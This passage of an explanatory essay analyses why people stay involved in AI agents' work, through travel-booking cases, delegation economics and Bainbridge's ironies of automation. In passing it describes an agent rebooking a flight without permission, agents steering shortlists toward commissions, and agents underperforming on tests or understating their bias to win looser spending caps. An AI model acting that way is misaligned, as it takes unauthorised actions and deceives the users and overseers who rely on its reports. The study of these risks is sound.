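# Why people stay involved in the work of AI agents: required and desired human involvement

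## Human-agent systems, and required versus desired involvement

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service, without a person directing each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The model receives the goal, chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and buy things. People still take part in much of this work. They supply facts the agent lacks, review drafts, approve purchases and sometimes take over the task. They stay involved partly because the work would go wrong without them or a rule requires it, and partly because they want to. The same action, such as clicking a "confirm" button, can be both required and desired.

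Booking a flight includes most of the points at which a person can enter an agent's work. In November 2026, for AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a travel writer gave Google's Gemini agent the goal of booking a nonstop flight from any Washington-area airport to Cancún, with set dates and bag rules. The agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare. It stopped at the traveller-information page to ask for details, which the writer typed into the chat, and stopped again to ask whether to go ahead. Meta's agent, Muse, took three minutes and found a fare $138 cheaper. It explained the trade-off between a cheap option with a tight layover and another with more beach time, then asked whether the writer was ready to book and, if so, for passport and contact details.

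A person can also take over from the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, which announced a browsing agent the company has since retired, describes a takeover mode in which the user typed login and payment details directly into the browser while the agent recorded nothing. So a traveller sets the goal and may then answer questions, review steps, approve the purchase or take over, in any combination.

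### What counts as a human-agent system

Definitions of an AI agent differ, and OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares the features they cite. Autonomy, which comes in degrees, is the feature that matters most for human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an inventory of agents in use, includes only systems that can make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It describes their autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) explains such roles. A collaborator plans alongside the agent, edits its work freely and can take control at any time. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission.

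Autonomy makes an agent useful, but it also reduces people's control. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses the standard example of a driverless taxi. A rider who had to specify every turn and every touch of the brake would gain nothing from the car. Instead, the rider gives a destination and the car works out how to get there, which leaves the rider little say over how it does so.

A human-agent system gives people back some of that say. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a framework in which people actively provide information, feedback or control while interacting with an agent. Information is anything the agent lacks or cannot reliably infer, such as login credentials, payment details, expert knowledge or unwritten constraints. Feedback is any judgement on what the agent has produced, from a simple rating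 to a detailed correction. Control is the authority to override, redirect or halt the agent. In the Cancún booking, the passport number is information, a complaint that the layover is too tight is feedback, and blocking the purchase is control.

A system can be a human-agent system whether the person or the agent starts the exchange. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that reverses the usual arrangement. The agent runs the work and calls on a person, much as it would call on a search engine, whenever it needs a human capability, private information or an authorisation.

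Zou and colleagues include a purpose in their definition, saying that people take part to improve performance, reliability and safety. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) lists the same three contributions and adds explicit accountability. None of these purposes covers a traveller who takes part because they enjoy planning a trip. Zou and colleagues do adopt a five-level Human Agency Scale, which runs from full automation to continuous human work. However, they describe it as measuring the "desired or required" level of involvement, which combines two things that can conflict. It is better to leave purpose out and define a human-agent system as any arrangement in which people give an AI agent information, feedback or control while it works, whatever their reasons.

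### A test for keeping the person in

Three quantities are enough to separate the reasons. Let *g* be the gain in the result from the person's involvement, meaning how much better the outcome is, on average, than the one the agent would reach alone. Let *c* be the cost of that involvement in time, attention and delay. Let *v* be the value the person puts on taking part, apart from any effect on the result. With all three in the same unit, involvement is worth keeping when

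*g* + *v* > *c*.

If *g* alone exceeds *c*, the result justifies the involvement regardless of how the person feels about it. If *g* is less than *c* but *g* + *v* exceeds *c*, the involvement is worth keeping only because somebody wants it.

Suppose a traveller spends an evening reworking an itinerary that an agent has already put together. The changes improve the trip by 4, but giving up the evening is a loss of 10. Judged by the trip alone, the traveller is worse off by 6. But the traveller also values having shaped the holiday at 8, which brings the total benefit to 12 and makes the evening worthwhile by a margin of 2. The desire to be involved made the difference, but it would not have been enough on its own, since 8 is also less than 10. If the changes had improved the trip by only 1, the total benefit would have been 9, and the same traveller would have done better to leave the itinerary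 alone.

For a simple check, *g* is the chance that the agent errs, times the chance that the person notices, times the loss avoided. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) describes a case, cited by a law firm, in which an AI concierge reserved a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller who was flying to Naples, Italy. If an agent makes this kind of mistake in one booking out of 200, a traveller who reads the confirmation catches four in five, and each mistake costs $600, then *g* is 0.005 × 0.8 × 600, or $2.40 a booking. With time valued at $24 an hour, half a minute of reading costs 20 cents, so the check saves, on average, twelve times what it costs. Spending an hour redoing the agent's whole search by hand would cost $24 and save only $3 on average, even if it caught every mistake.

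The example also shows why the test should be applied to each piece of involvement separately rather than to "the human" as a whole. The value of *c* rises quickly as involvement becomes more frequent. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency that automation was meant to bring, so designers have to choose the conditions under which an agent stops for a person.

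*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 397 test tasks for human-agent systems, shows the same thing with one flight rebooking run three ways. The customer wanted the cheapest economy flights a day later. In the first run, the agent worked alone, kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without permission. In the second, the agent asked about the cabin, showed the customer the flights it had found and got authorisation before changing anything, and the booking was correct. In the third, the customer led, volunteering details and authorising even the agent's look at the reservation. The booking was again correct, but it took 50% more turns. So *g* was large between the first run and the second but zero between the second and the third, where *c* rose.

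Across all the tasks, having a person take part as an equal partner raised the average success rate of five models by 8.4 percentage points, but the effect varied widely. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, lost 0.2 because it could not use its partner's input. So *g* depends on both the agent and the task. These values are out of date, since the models are from 2024 and 2025 and current agents are far stronger. The "people" were also simulated by a language model. This set-up can measure *g*, and the number of extra turns gives a rough idea of *c*, but there was no *v* to measure, because no real person was there to enjoy taking part or resent being left out.

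The terms *g*, *c* and *v* may fall on different people. All three fall on a traveller planning a private holiday. An employer who pays for a worker's time and gets none of the worker's satisfaction has reason to keep the worker involved only where *g* exceeds *c*, unless the satisfaction benefits the firm indirectly, for instance because staff stay longer.

### Strict necessity, and rules

Some involvement is strictly necessary, meaning that the result is unacceptable unless the person takes part. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for a tool that does web tasks on a user's behalf, the tool cannot sign in to websites or complete payments, and the task stops if a site requires either. The tool can find a flight, but a person has to buy the ticket. The time and effort this takes matter only in deciding whether to buy a ticket at all.

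This kind of necessity often comes from how a company has built its product, and another company may build it differently. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a booking in November 2026 in which an agent searched for, paid for and ticketed a flight without seeing the card number. The customer no longer had to type in payment details but still had to approve the specific flight and the amount. The payment system checked the charge against that approval, and the payment would not have gone ahead if the two had not matched.

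A rule can also require a person's involvement when the result doesn't depend on it. That same month, United Airlines barred unauthorised third-party agents from booking on travellers' behalf. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that the airline cited security risks and federal regulations, including rules that require travellers to verify in person that their luggage contains no banned substances. An agent could not satisfy such a rule even if it knew exactly what was in the luggage. For a traveller with a harmless suitcase, *g* is zero and *v* is probably zero too, but the traveller must still make the declaration. The rule was presumably written with safety in mind, but travellers cannot decide at check-in whether it is worth applying to them. Not all rules serve the person they involve. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told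 CBS News that United did not want another powerful intermediary in its sales.

Human involvement is required if the result would be unacceptable without it, if it improves the result enough to justify the time, effort and money it takes, or if a rule mandates it. It is desired if a person values it apart from any effect on the result. The same act can be both. For example, Rajnish Kumar, co-chief executive of the Indian travel agency Ixigo, said in The Business Times' *Last to board* that travellers still want to review and approve key decisions, as they have for two decades, and that their doing so limits wrong bookings and cancellation charges.

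### Understanding the activity and having a say in it

Involvement can also give people two different things: understanding, which is knowing what is going on and why, and a say, which is the power to decide some part of the matter. Someone on a guided tour may want to know everything about the route without deciding any of it, while another traveller insists on choosing the hotel but does not care how the reservation system works. Understanding and a say can each be required for the result or desired by the person, so there are four combinations.

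Before an agent makes a purchase, the person approving it needs to understand what they are approving. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the approval screen should show the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers affected and any restrictions, and that a bare "shall I proceed?" may be too brief. In the arithmetic above, the check was worth $2.40 because the traveller noticed four errors in five. A traveller who sees only the word "Naples" notices none, so *g* drops to zero even though they still click to approve.

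A person's say can be required even when they understand the options no better than the agent does. In the travel-planning half of their study, Tang and colleagues had the agent consult the participant when it faced a trade-off between cost and comfort, or when several valid itineraries remained. The agent can't work out from facts about flights how much an extra hour of sleep is worth to the traveller. If it guesses wrong, the trip is worse, so the result depends on the traveller's choice.

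Browsing is the clearest case of desired understanding. AI Central's *Search twice, book once* divides trip planning into an early stage of looking at destinations and imagining itineraries, and a late stage of comparing fares and reading cancellation policies. The early stage has always felt more like recreation than work, so an agent that instantly returned the ideal destination would take away something the traveller enjoys. Because most people would gladly hand over the fare comparison, the two stages can require opposite designs.

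People may also want a say in decisions that don't require their involvement. Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg*, a Swedish report, cites a survey of 3,250 travellers in which 63% wanted to use AI to watch hotel prices, but only 44% were comfortable letting it plan their route. The report interprets this to mean that people are happy for a computer to find a cheaper room but would still rather choose for themselves where to have dinner. An agent that knew a traveller's tastes well might pick an equally good restaurant, but the traveller may still want to make the choice. The survey cannot prove that wanting to choose is the motive, since some respondents may have expected bad routes. Experiments in which people give up money to keep a decision are better evidence.

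### Why the balance shifts as agents improve

A better agent makes fewer mistakes for a person to catch. If the agent in the earlier example booked the wrong place once in 20,000 bookings instead of once in 200, reading the confirmation would be worth 2.4 cents, and the result would no longer justify the 20 cents of attention it takes. A better agent doesn't always lower *g*, because people tend to give a more capable agent larger jobs, and a rare mistake in an expensive booking can cost more than a common one in a cheap booking. *c* changes too, for example when one approval replaces a page of forms. But the pleasure of choosing where to eat doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, so *v* can stay the same while *g* and *c* change.

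It is therefore important to know which of the two lies behind a person's reluctance to delegate, but stated reluctance usually mixes them. One can separate them by asking people whether they would still take part if they were certain that the result would be as good without them. Fear of a botched booking disappears under that assumption, so it is a belief about *g*, however strongly felt, while any reluctance that remains is due to *v*.

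The Tribune's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* reports survey answers from Skift Research and McKinsey that bear indirectly on this question. Of the travellers surveyed, 74% preferred to finalise bookings themselves. Asked what would build their trust in automated booking, 30% wanted a record of accurate recommendations, which is a condition about *g* that a good agent can meet. Another 52% wanted to review and change details before confirmation, which could be a safeguard against errors, a wish for a say, or both. Only 14% said nothing would persuade them. They are the most likely to be acting on *v*, although someone who distrusts all evidence about AI would give the same answer.

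Survey wording also matters a good deal. AFAR mentions a Skift survey in which 2% of leisure travellers would let an autonomous agent book a ticket for them. *5 Forces Affecting Travel Choices* (Poder, 2026) reports a Harris Poll survey in which a third would let an agent book $1,000 of travel without approval. That survey was for Mastercard, which sells payment services for agents. A gap that wide is hard to explain by taste. Harteveldt expects agents to be commonplace in flight booking within three years, and if he is right, much of today's hesitation was about *g*.

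## Keeping a decision because the agent lacks information or has different aims

A traveller may have reason to keep a decision even when the agent makes no mistake that anyone would recognise, such as booking a hotel in the wrong Naples. Two itineraries may both be sensible, and the better one depends on what the traveller likes, which an outsider can't check. Or the agent may favour a hotel that suits the company behind the agent. Economists have long studied both problems as delegation, which means handing a task or a decision to someone else. The reasons their work gives for keeping a say concern only *g*, the gain in the result.

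### Preferences that are hard to pass on

Much of what an agent needs to know is private information held by the person. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may follow the instruction exactly and buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out had they thought of it.

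Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to see how well people can convey their preferences to an AI. Each subject first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, for example between a certain sum and a four-in-five chance of a larger one. With these choices still on the screen, they then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Next, they decided whether an AI should receive their past choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the experimenters would use them to score the AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these new choices twice, once from the past choices and once from the instructions. The AI's picks could determine the subject's bonus, so vague instructions could cost them money.

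Ellis and Huang analysed 267 of the 296 people who finished, excluding those whose instructions were uninformative or contained pasted text. The AI correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from past choices and 71% from written instructions. With no information about the person, it still got 65% right, partly because some lotteries are plainly better than others, so the instructions added only 6 points and the past choices 9. The AI did as well with two past choices from the harder questions as it did with the instructions. Two from the easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%, since nearly everyone answers those the same way.

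The problem was mostly that the subjects described their preferences poorly, although good descriptions were possible for most of them. When Claude wrote the instructions from a subject's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, about the same as with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects'. The subjects wrote more often about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote about "expected value", the average payout.

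Subjects also could not tell which source gave better predictions for them. Past choices did better for 46% of subjects, instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of subjects picked the better source, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because 82% picked the source they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who chose their own instructions expected, on average, that the instructions would predict better, but the past choices did.

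Even with the better source, the AI and the person would have chosen differently about one time in four. That figure overstates the loss from delegating. The AI matched 99% of choices on the easy questions and 69% on the hard ones, where the two lotteries were often close in value and a "wrong" pick cost little. People are also inconsistent when a choice is close, and no agent can predict that. A more capable model may not help much, since a standard economic formula for risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, and replacing Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results. A longer record of choices might help more. For designers of human-agent systems, the experiment suggests asking people to make a few difficult choices early on, as well as asking what they want.

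In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 15 people train an AI agent to decide for them whether doctors should attempt resuscitation if they could no longer speak for themselves. Across five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, participants and agent agreed on 86.7% of decisions. The paper also cites research in which human proxies, usually relatives, misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the participants were imagining their illnesses and had trained the agent only minutes before. But *g* still depends on the alternative, and a patient who has lost the capacity to decide cannot keep the decision and has to rely on somebody else's idea of what they would have wanted.

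### What instructions leave open

A traveller could try to prevent the long layover by writing longer instructions, but even instructions that cover layovers and overnight arrivals may omit what to do if the airline changes its timetable during the booking. Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract when it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance, either because nobody can foresee them all or because listing them would cost too much. Somebody must still decide what to do when an unlisted circumstance arises. The right to make those decisions is called residual control.

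A person keeps residual control by telling an agent to stop and ask whenever something unexpected comes up, and hands it over by telling the agent to use its judgement. If the agent knew the person's preferences and worked only to satisfy them, the result would be the same whoever held control. Who holds it matters because the agent may use its discretion for other purposes.

An AI agent has aims in the sense that its choices are consistent enough for people to predict them by assuming it pursues a goal. Those aims can differ from the user's because training produced something the developers didn't intend, or because the developers wanted something different from the user. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines the second case, for companies that buy AI models to advise on business decisions. The vendor has already trained the model towards values such as safety and honesty, and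 the buyer can change the model's instructions but not that training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after this training, using 20 business scenarios with two defensible options each. The trained version was much less able to switch its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The training also changed how the model ranked the interests of groups such as employees and shareholders. A company whose priorities differ from the vendor's therefore has a reason to keep the final choice, although the vendor may have had a good reason for the limits.

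### Formal and real authority

Keeping the final choice doesn't guarantee control over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its model of a boss and a subordinate can also describe a traveller and an AI agent.

The possible bookings all look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than booking nothing. By investigating, the traveller has probability *E* of learning what every booking is worth, and the agent has probability *e*. The traveller's favourite booking is worth *B* to the traveller, and the agent's favourite is worth *αB* to the traveller on average. The number *α*, which is at most 1, measures how closely their interests agree. At *α* = 1, the agent's favourite is as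 good for the traveller as the traveller's own.

Suppose the traveller holds formal authority. A traveller who has investigated picks their own favourite and can ignore the agent's advice. A traveller who hasn't investigated hears the agent's recommendation and accepts it, since *αB* is better than nothing and overruling the agent would mean picking blindly. If neither has learned anything, nobody books. The traveller can therefore expect

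*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*,

less the cost of investigating. With *B* = 100, *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.6, this comes to 20 + 43.2, or 63.2. The traveller approves every booking, but the traveller's own knowledge settles the matter only 20% of the time. In another 72% of cases the agent's preference decides it, and the traveller has formal authority without real authority. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is perfectly rational. Inattentive or tired reviewers are a further problem.

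If the traveller gives up formal authority, the agent books its own favourite whenever it knows the options, and the traveller's expected benefit falls to 56. The difference of 7.2 is what the right to decide is worth, and it equals

*E* × *e* × (1 − *α*) × *B*.

The right to decide changes the outcome only if every term in this product is above zero, which means both sides must know the options and disagree about them. A traveller who never investigates gets an expected benefit of 54 with or without that right, so an approval button adds nothing to their result. Investigating one trip in five and keeping the decision raises the expected benefit by 9.2, which is worthwhile only if the burden of investigating is smaller than that gain.

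One exception is a person who knows little but can insist on evidence. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which some of the subordinate's possible proposals would lose the boss money. The boss can refuse to approve a proposal until the subordinate proves that it isn't one of these. Likewise, a traveller who can't judge 40 hotels can still refuse to book until the agent shows the cancellation terms, provided the traveller can verify them.

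In the model, real authority can also pass to agents without anyone changing the rules. A boss with too many subordinates has less time to look into each proposal, so *E* falls and the subordinates' preferences prevail more often. Someone who supervises ten AI agents is in the same position. By contrast, *E* is high without extra work on matters that the person already knows well from experience. Aghion and Tirole predict that a company will keep decisions about its core activities for this reason.

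Their main argument for delegating applies less well to AI. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule a proposal has less reason to work on it, so a boss who keeps formal authority gets less initiative. There is no obvious reason a software agent would search less thoroughly because its user might say no. If it doesn't, a user who keeps a decision gives up less with an AI agent than with an employee, though the user's time is just as valuable.

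Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can go ahead without approval and the boss can stop the project later. Stopping it causes some loss, so the boss intervenes only when leaving it alone would cause a greater one. For example, an agent can buy a refundable booking at once, and the traveller can look at it in the evening and cancel if it is bad enough to justify the trouble. A non-refundable ticket needs approval beforehand.

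The number of options a person sees matters, as well as who approves them. Park applies the distinction to AI systems that propose a menu of options and describe the trade-offs between them, and argues that such a system can gain real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. An agent might go through 40 hotels and present three, leaving the traveller free to choose any of them or reject them all. If the agent favoured hotels that pay a commission, the one the traveller would have liked best may be among the 37 it left out, and comparing the three carefully won't reveal that. To regain some real authority, the traveller has to influence or check how the shortlist is made, for instance by setting the criteria, asking what the agent left out, or occasionally searching themselves.

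### Limits on what the agent may do

A person can also set limits in advance and let the agent decide freely within them. The standard economic model of delegation shows when this is better than handing over the decision or keeping it. Suppose the best action is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows the number and the person doesn't. The person's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the best one, so large errors matter disproportionately. The agent aims too high by a fixed amount *b*, its bias.

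Under full delegation, every action is too high by *b*, so the loss is *b*². A person who decides without the agent's information does best to choose the midpoint, 0.5, and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. The person can also delegate but cap how high the agent's action can be. The best cap is 1 − *b*, which gives an average loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3. These formulas hold for a bias of up to 0.5.

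| Bias *b* | Loss, full delegation | Loss, deciding uninformed | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, a person who could only hand over the decision or keep it would keep it, though only just. The cap is better than both. Suppose an agent can spend from $0 to $1,000 on extras for a trip, such as insurance, tours and seat upgrades. It tends to spend $300 too much, so the traveller sets a cap of $700. On trips that call for less than $400, the cap has no effect and the agent still overspends by $300. On the other trips it spends exactly $700, which is too much if the right amount is $550 and too little if it is $900, but never wrong by more than $300. The right amounts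 for these trips range from $400 to $1,000, and $700 is the best cap because it is the average of that range.

In 40% of cases the loss is 0.09, the same as under full delegation. In the other 60% it averages 0.03, so the average loss across all cases is 0.054.

A cap also keeps *c*, the cost of being involved, low, because the traveller sets it once and needn't look at each purchase. But it reduces the value of further involvement. Finding out the right amount for each trip would reduce the traveller's loss to zero. Without a cap, that would be worth up to 0.083 a trip, the loss from deciding uninformed. With a cap, it is worth only 0.054, so some inquiries that would have been worthwhile without the cap no longer are.

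The traveller in this example knows the agent's bias, but people seldom do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out the best cap when the person knows only how likely various biases are. If the bias has an average of *m* and a variance of *s*², the best cap is 1 − √(*m*² + *s*²), as long as no possible bias is larger than the cap. For a given average bias, uncertainty therefore lowers the best cap. If the bias is known to be 0.3, the best cap is 0.70. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is still 0.3, but the best cap falls to 0.64.

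Asking the agent about its bias wouldn't help, because an agent that could get a looser cap by reporting a small bias would do so whatever its true bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in this setting, offering the agent a menu of permissions works no better than setting a single cap. Tests of ability can help only if more capable agents are also less biased. An agent can hide an ability by underperforming but can't fake one it lacks, so the person could then safely give more freedom to agents that pass harder tests. If more capable agents are more biased, the person would want to restrict them more, so the agents would gain by failing the tests and testing wouldn't help.

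Bergemann and colleagues use the same model to ask what interpretability is worth. The word usually refers to methods for understanding how an AI system works, but here it means a smaller variance in the person's beliefs about the agent's bias. Under full delegation, the expected loss is *m*² + *s*², so moving from believing that the bias is either 0.1 or 0.5 to being certain that it is 0.3 reduces the loss from 0.130 to 0.090. Interpretability is worth much less when the person sets the best cap in each case. The loss then falls only from 0.057 to 0.054, because the cap already prevents the worst of what the more biased agent would do.

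With a larger average bias, an agent whose bias is known can even be worse than one whose bias is uncertain. An agent with a known bias of 0.4 produces an average loss of 0.075 under its best cap, while one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5 produces 0.073, because the less biased version makes good use of its freedom and the cap restrains the more biased one. This compares two ways of building an agent, and it doesn't mean that people lose by learning about the agent they have. Someone who discovered whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5 before setting the cap would reduce the average loss to 0.069.

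The cap depends only on the sum *m*² + *s*², so lower average bias and lower uncertainty can substitute for each other in setting it. But each also makes the other more valuable. A less biased agent gets more freedom, which makes it more useful to be sure about that agent, and being sure makes the freedom safer. Bergemann and colleagues describe these examples as deliberately stylised. The agent always knows the best action and always errs upwards, so the exact caps don't show where to set a real spending limit. It should still hold in practice that a limit can be better than both extremes, and that it should be tighter for an agent whose aims are less certain.

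### Who may hand over an account

People may not be free to decide how much to delegate, because much of what agents do takes place inside accounts with other companies, and those companies may object. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent at all. They define a delegation right as the right to authorise software to do what the account holder may already do by hand. The account holder can withdraw the authorisation at any time and still owns the account, and the agent gets no powers that the account holder lacks.

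Zhang and Xu treat this as a question of residual control, meaning who decides what a contract leaves open, because account terms were mostly written for people who would use the site themselves. If the platform can veto agents, it can protect security and other users' privacy. But it can also wait until users and agent makers have invested in making an agent work on its site, then block the agent or demand a share of the gains. Users and agent makers who expect this invest less. Giving users an unconditional right to delegate reduces that problem, but agent makers don't bear all the harm when an agent overloads the site or exposes somebody else's messages. Zhang and Xu favour certification, under which a platform must admit agents that meet set standards and may refuse the others. Their simulations support this, but the numbers are illustrative and don't measure any real dispute.

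One such dispute has been in the American courts since November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, whose shopping assistant logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and places orders at their request. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and that the customers' permission didn't change this. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the order never took effect because it was stayed pending appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, under the federal anti-hacking law, the court treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. This was partly because the assistant worked through the customer's own computer and Perplexity's servers never communicated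 directly with Amazon's.

Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not select the best price or product for a customer. This is a claim about *g*, and Amazon has its own interest in the answer. The judges found this evidence of harm weak and abstract. Perplexity said that Amazon objected to agents because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

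The ruling didn't give users a general right to delegate. Cooley notes that the court left open claims based on a website's terms of service, and that an agent that is more autonomous or contacts a site directly might lead to a different result. Amazon invoked its terms in September, when it blocked Meta's Muse agent with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions customers have accepted, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, although Meta had said at launch that Muse couldn't see people's passwords. At the start of December, a judge cut back Amazon's amended suit but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity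 Clear Dismissal Bid*).

Under the block, a rule requires Muse users to be involved when they shop at Amazon, however well the agent would have chosen. Zhang and Xu compare this to the gap between formal and real authority, because the customer holds the account but the platform controls how the customer may use it.

### When this reason disappears

Apart from such rules, a person would have no reason to keep a decision for the sake of the result if the agent shared their aims, they knew that it did, and they could easily tell it their preferences. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the right to decide is worth nothing when *α* is 1. In the delegation model, the best cap rises to 1, which means no limit, as the bias falls to zero.

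A person may have reason to limit an agent that shares their aims if they can't be sure that it does. Suppose an agent has no bias, but its user thinks a bias of 0 and a bias of 0.2 are equally likely. By Bergemann and colleagues' formula, the user should set a cap of 0.86. The cap is sensible given what the user knows, but with this agent it only prevents some good choices. A long record of good decisions, or better tools for inspecting the agent, would justify removing the cap even if the agent itself didn't change.

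Even an agent that knows and shares a person's aims has to ask if it doesn't know what the person likes. The answer improves the result even though the two have no conflict. Preferences also change. Sim and colleagues point out that people seldom revise their written end-of-life wishes, so a statement made in good health may still be in use after the person has become ill and thinks differently. An agent working from an old record would have the same problem, so the person would need to be involved again from time to time.

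How closely an agent meets these conditions depends on the task. An agent ordering a household's weekly groceries comes close, because hundreds of past orders show what the household likes, a biased choice is easy to notice, and a bad one costs a few dollars. An agent choosing where someone should retire is much further from meeting them. Most people make that decision once, so the agent has no past choices to learn from, and they may find out what they want only by visiting a few towns.

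## Understanding an activity well enough to supervise it

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the right to decide is useful only if the person who holds it knows the options, which they can learn about by investigating. Real supervisors can't always do this, because how much they can find out, and how fast, depends on whether they have done the work recently and have been following it that day.

Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent to rebook passengers when a storm closes an airport, and a clerk has to take over if the agent gets stuck. The clerk must notice that something has gone wrong, work out what the agent has already done, and finish the job while passengers queue. A clerk who rebooked passengers by hand every week could do this, but one who has only watched an agent do it for two years might not be able to, even with the same job title and the same power to overrule the agent. If the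 clerk doesn't understand the work, the gain in the result from having a person there, *g*, shrinks to almost nothing.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how supervisors get into this position. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where automatic controllers ran the process. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to watch the controller and take over when it fails.

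Taking over a process requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and quickly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may become inexperienced again. Unsteady readings are then hard to interpret, because they could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own corrections. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal operation.

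Knowledge also fades without frequent use. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching alone doesn't replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

Even a highly skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over from an automatic controller at once has no time to do this and must act on very little information. The clerk is in the same position if the agent stops partway through rebooking 200 passengers.

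Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. It's also hard for an operator to check the controller's decisions. If a company installed the controller because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't redo the decisions in time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

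The operator therefore still handles the rare, difficult cases but loses the practice and current knowledge needed to handle them well. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

Automation can still make the work safer overall if the agent's failure rate falls enough to make up for the clerk's lost practice. Suppose the rebooking agent fails on one booking in 100, a failure costs $2,000 unless the clerk rescues it, and the clerk rescues 80% of failures. Unrescued failures then cost an average of $4 per booking. An improved agent fails half as often, but the clerk, now out of practice, rescues only 40% of failures, so the average cost rises to $6. If the agent instead failed once in 1,000 bookings, the cost would fall to $1.20, even with the clerk rescuing only 40%. In this example, the failure rate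 has to fall by more than two-thirds to bring the average cost below the original $4.

Some failures don't require an operator who understands the process. If a process can stop cheaply and safely, Bainbridge recommended that it shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, no operator can help, so the response has to be automatic. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. The argument for having an operator who understands the process is strongest when the work can't simply stop but a person has minutes or hours to act. For example, if an agent rebooking passengers gets stuck before it cancels anything, the passengers still have their old seats. If it has already cancelled those seats and can't find new ones, a clerk who knows what to do has to step in.

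Operators may also value their skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators would switch the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Running it by hand would have kept them in practice, which helps the result, but it may also have made a boring job bearable and preserved their standing among colleagues. Those last two reasons belong to *v*, the value a person puts on taking part.

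### Situation awareness and the stages of automation

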